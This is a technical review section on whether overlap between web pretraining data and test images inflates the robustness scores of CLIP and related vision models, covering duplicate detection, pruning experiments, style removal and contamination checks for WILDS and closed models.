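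## Whether overlap with pretraining data inflates robustness

OOD test images are absent from the task's training set, but a model pretrained on much of the web may have learned from them or from very similar images.

Pretraining data can overlap with a test set in three ways. It may contain copies of the test images. It may contain near neighbours of them, such as a different sketch of the same breed of dog. Or it may just contain the same kind of image, such as many sketches when the test set is made of sketches.

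Copies of test images in the pretraining data make a score misleading because the model may have memorised the answers. Pretraining on images that are merely similar to the test images is often what a user wants. An ecologist who works with infrared photographs, for example, loses nothing if the model has already learned from others like them. However, a good score then predicts less about other uses, because the accuracy may not extend to kinds of image that the pretraining data lacks.

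### Copies of test images

Developers can remove copies of test data before training or measure their effect afterwards. Radford and colleagues measured the effect for CLIP, because removal requires knowing every test in advance.

CLIP's developers first searched for copies of test images in the pretraining data using CLIP's own image vectors. This worked badly because photographs of two different footballs could have almost identical vectors, while two versions of one picture of fur, resized by different algorithms, could have quite different ones. They then trained a separate network on about 30 million pretraining images to give an image and a distorted version of it similar vectors, and to give different images dissimilar ones. For each test set, they inspected the closest matches by hand, chose a similarity threshold, and split the test images into "overlap" and "clean".

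If a share $p$ of the test images overlaps with the pretraining data, then

$$
\mathrm{acc}_{\text{all}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} = p\,(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{overlap}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}).
$$

If a fraction $p$ of the test examples also appear in the pretraining data, and the model's accuracy on the rest is $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}$, the estimated inflation can't exceed $p\,(1-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})$, even if the model gets every overlapping example right. A small overlap therefore can't explain a large advantage.

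Across 35 datasets, the median overlap with CLIP's pretraining data was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%. The detector found no overlap in nine of them. Overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The largest increase was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. These figures imply that CLIP was about 5 points more accurate on the copies than on the other photographs.

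Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photo was taken, had the most overlap with CLIP's pretraining data (21.5%), but the overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. The duplicated photos' captions often didn't mention the location, so CLIP learned little about the answer from them.

Radford and colleagues note that they couldn't check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images. They also note that the overlapping images may be easier or harder than the rest, which would hide or exaggerate the effect of overlap on accuracy. In one video dataset, many of the frames flagged as copies were black frames between scenes, and accuracy on the overlap was about 20% lower.

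*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the analysis for assuming that overlapping images are like the rest of the test set. Its own check, on a public subset of CLIP's data, suggests that similar images help CLIP under natural shifts. However, the check used a CLIP encoder to find duplicates, an approach Radford and colleagues had abandoned, so many of the matches may be similar images rather than duplicates.

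ObjectNet gives cleaner evidence because its images are newer than CLIP's training data, so CLIP can't have trained on copies of them. Zero-shot CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, compared with 68.5% for a large EfficientNet whose ImageNet accuracy was 12 points higher.

Near-duplicates of test images are also rare in LAION. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that LAION contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch, 1.0% of those in ImageNet-R and none of those in ObjectNet. LAION contains near-duplicates of 0.1% of ImageNet's validation images, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 2.7% of them. Near-duplicates therefore probably raise the in-distribution scores of ordinary ImageNet classifiers more than CLIP's.

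### Removing near neighbours

The main experiment of Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how near neighbours in the training data affect accuracy. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their vectors in a CLIP model. Accuracy rose with similarity. A LAION-trained CLIP correctly classified 35% of the test sketches whose closest LAION image had a similarity of only 0.38, but up to 69% of those with a near-identical match. This correlation doesn't show that near neighbours raise accuracy, because popular subjects may be both common on the web and easy to recognise.

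They therefore removed the neighbours and retrained CLIP. For each test image $t$, they found its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet's training set $I$,

$$
s^*(t) = \max_{x \in I} s(t, x),
$$

and deleted every LAION image $x$ with $s(t,x) > s^*(t)$. Suppose that the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6. The rule then deletes every LAION image more similar to the sketch than that, including close sketches of other dogs. They also added ImageNet's training images to the LAION data, with simple captions. Each test image was then exactly as far from its closest training image as it is for an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

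The researchers started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch on each pruned set. The table gives zero-shot accuracies.

| Training set | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet, unpruned | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
| Pruned against ImageNet Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
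| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 45.1 |
| Pruned against six test sets together | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

Pruning against ImageNet Sketch lowered accuracy on that test set by 5.4 points, the largest effect of pruning against any single test set. Pruning against ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet's validation set removed fewer than 400,000 images each time and changed accuracy on the corresponding test set by less than half a point.

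Most of the effective robustness remained after pruning. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy as the pruned model should score about 14% on ImageNet Sketch. The pruned model scored 44.8%, about 31 points higher, and the unpruned model was about 36 points above the expected score. Near neighbours thus account for roughly 15% of the effective robustness on the test where they mattered most.

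The rule depends on how well CLIP's vectors capture similarity. Similarities from a larger CLIP model correlated with the original ones at 0.80 to 0.93, which is reassuring, but the rule may still have missed some close neighbours.

More importantly, the rule is limited because it matches only the distance to the closest training image, not how many others are nearly as close. After LAION was pruned against ImageNet Sketch, it still had 8.9 million images whose similarity was more than 90% of the threshold for removal, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

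### Removing a whole style

The pruned training sets still contained many sketches and paintings, so the experiment didn't test whether CLIP can recognise a style it has never seen. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. Even the set pruned against all six tests in the 2023 experiment was at least 6.4% renditions.

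They then selected 57 million images that were almost certainly natural, and trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on these and on other sets of the same size. The table gives average accuracies on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training set, 57 million images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
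| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when trained without them. The third row controls for the possibility that the strict selection of natural images also removed something else that matters. Putting renditions back was enough to restore the accuracy. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

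The model trained only on natural images kept its effective robustness on tests of natural images, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Training on varied photographs therefore seems to be enough for robustness to other photographs, while robustness to sketches depends mostly on having sketches in the training data.

Some ability transfers between styles. Models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also found that CLIP models trained on a diverse mix of styles generalised better to a style they had not seen in training than models trained on natural images alone.

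### Diversity and the frequency of concepts

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: training set size, training set diversity, text supervision during training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Diversity was the main cause, and the other four contributed little or nothing. The later experiments described above help explain this result by showing that diversity gives CLIP examples of many styles and situations, so fewer test images are of a kind missing from its training data.

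This also explains why the 2023 and 2024 experiments led to such different conclusions about the same tests. CLIP remained robust in 2023, when the closest images were removed but others in the same style were kept, while much of its robustness to renditions disappeared in 2024, when the style itself was removed.

Coverage is a matter of degree. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counts how often each concept appears in the pretraining data and finds that zero-shot accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of that number:

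$$
\mathrm{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n .
$$

If going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept adds 5 points, the next 5 points require 10,000 examples. Concepts that never appeared in pretraining had the lowest average accuracy. This suggests that a larger web crawl of the same kind will improve zero-shot accuracy on rare species only slowly.

Radford and colleagues had seen similar effects. They trained one model on photographs from YFCC, a dataset drawn from a photo-sharing site, and another on an equally large sample of CLIP's training data. The two models had almost the same average zero-shot accuracy over many datasets (29.6% and 30.0%), but their scores on individual datasets differed greatly. The YFCC model scored 19.9% on Birdsnap, compared with 4.5% for the other model, and 48.6% on a flower dataset, compared with 21.7%. This is probably because photographers take many pictures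 of birds and flowers.

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most clearly exposed a gap in CLIP's pretraining data. Zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, while a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels scored 92.5%. The pretraining data contained almost no images like these digits, although CLIP did well on computer-rendered text, which is common on the web.

### What is known for WILDS

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ImageNet and tests derived from it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues considered iWildCam and FMoW for the 2023 experiment but left them out because zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 scored only 7.45% and 12.96% on them. Scores that low leave little room for pruning to reduce them.

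CLIP's training data could include copies of WILDS images. CLIP appeared in 2021, after the 2018 papers that introduced FMoW and Camelyon17 and the 2020 competition that iWildCam comes from. But overlap is less likely because people usually download these datasets as archives, and CLIP trains only on images paired with text.

The low zero-shot scores also suggest that CLIP did not memorise the benchmarks' labels. It has a macro F1 of 15 on iWildCam and performs at chance on Camelyon17. Both scores would be higher if it had learned the images together with their labels, which for iWildCam are species names.

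However, low zero-shot scores can't rule out every effect of overlap. Copies with uninformative captions, like those in Country211, can still improve the image features, which fine-tuning can then use. This would raise OOD scores in particular, because earlier exposure to the test cameras gives the model information that the benchmark is meant to withhold. Earlier exposure to the ID cameras adds little, since fine-tuning trains the model on them anyway.

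Even unlabelled images can be valuable in this way, as ARM-BN's gain at Camelyon17's test hospital showed.

Gadre and colleagues removed near-copies of the iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17 test images from DataComp's training pool, which makes it the most direct safeguard against overlap for WILDS. On a standard copy detection test, their detector found 80% of the copies at 90% precision, while comparing CLIP embeddings found only 2% at the same precision.

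The detector flagged 2.8% of the 16.8 billion downloaded images, or about 470 million. The test sets together contain only about 700,000 images, so the detector flagged hundreds of web images for every test image. Many of these must be repeated copies of popular pictures or false alarms. The total combines all the test sets, so it doesn't show how many camera-trap photographs, satellite images or tissue patches were among the matches.

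Models trained on the cleaned pool were still more robust than ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet's shifted versions, which again suggests that copies aren't the main source of CLIP's robustness. To test this for WILDS, one could fine-tune DataComp's ViT-L/14 and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 in the same way on iWildCam and FMoW. If the two had similar OOD scores at the same ID score, copies would be an unlikely explanation for OpenAI's results.

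### Specialised models and shared archives

Overlap is a greater risk for specialised models, because their developers look for the same kinds of image that the benchmarks use. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, gives an example from British camera traps. Fergus fine-tuned a wildlife classifier on an archive built up over a decade and tested it on 21,640 photographs from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project with a separate collection. A later check found that 1,039 of the test photographs (4.8%) were already in the archive, 954 of them in the training set. They came from 25 of MammalWeb's 51 contributors.

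Fergus found the copies by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the contents of each file. This catches only exact copies, since resizing or recompressing a photograph changes its hash. Removing every burst that contained a copy left 20,212 photographs. A stricter test used only the 1,850 photographs from contributors with no copies, because the other contributors' cameras might also appear in the training set. Three related classifiers scored 88.8% to 91.4% on the larger set and 89.9% to 90.6% on the smaller one, so familiar cameras don't seem to have inflated the scores much here.

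For iWildCam, pretraining on other photographs from the test cameras could matter more than pretraining on copies of the test images. The test cameras would then no longer be new to the model, even if its pretraining data contained no test photographs. BioCLIP 2's developers removed near-copies of test images, but this does not remove other photographs from the same cameras. To find those, developers would need to compare camera identifiers or locations as well as images.

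Satellite models have a similar problem because the places in the test images can also appear in pretraining images. RS-SigLIP2MR's near-global training images probably include most FMoW sites, perhaps at another time or resolution, and SatMAE has probably trained on unlabelled FMoW images from the test years. Such models may be very useful for mapping later images, but their FMoW scores would be weak evidence of how they handle a period or place absent from pretraining.

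In pathology, test images could also enter pretraining data through scientific papers, since articles about tumour detection often reproduce patches from public slides. *Training CLIP models on Data from Scientific Papers* (2023) used DataComp's detector and test sets to check images from PubMed Central, the source of BiomedCLIP's figures. It removed 0.4% of the images it checked but didn't break that share down by test set. KEEP's high score in THUNDER's "wilds" column would be stronger evidence of robustness to a new hospital if KEEP's developers confirmed that no Camelyon slides were in the model's training data.

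### Models with undisclosed data

Outsiders can't search the training data of GPT or Gemini for copies of benchmark images, but they can search open datasets. *FineVision* (2025), which introduces a public training set for multimodal language models, compared the set's images with those of 66 public benchmarks. It counted two images as a match only if the cosine similarity of their vectors was at least 0.95, a strict threshold that reduces false alarms but may miss heavily altered copies.

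For a closed model, one can compare its accuracy on the public test images with its accuracy on images collected after its training ended. A drop alone proves little, because the new images may simply be harder. A reference model with known training data and no overlap with either set can help to correct for this. Let $a$ be the closed model's accuracy and $r$ the reference model's. The part of the drop that the difficulty of the new images doesn't explain is roughly

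$$
D = (a_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{new}}) - (r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}}).
$$

If the closed model falls from 85% to 75% and the reference model from 70% to 66%, $D$ is 6 points. This is only an estimate, since different images may be hard for the two models, but a large $D$ across several reference models would be a warning sign.

Camera traps suit this test because they produce new photographs every day. The photographs should come from cameras installed after the closed model's training ended, since new pictures from an old camera would still show a background that might be in the model's training data. The testers would also have to keep the photographs and labels private, or the next model could be trained on them.
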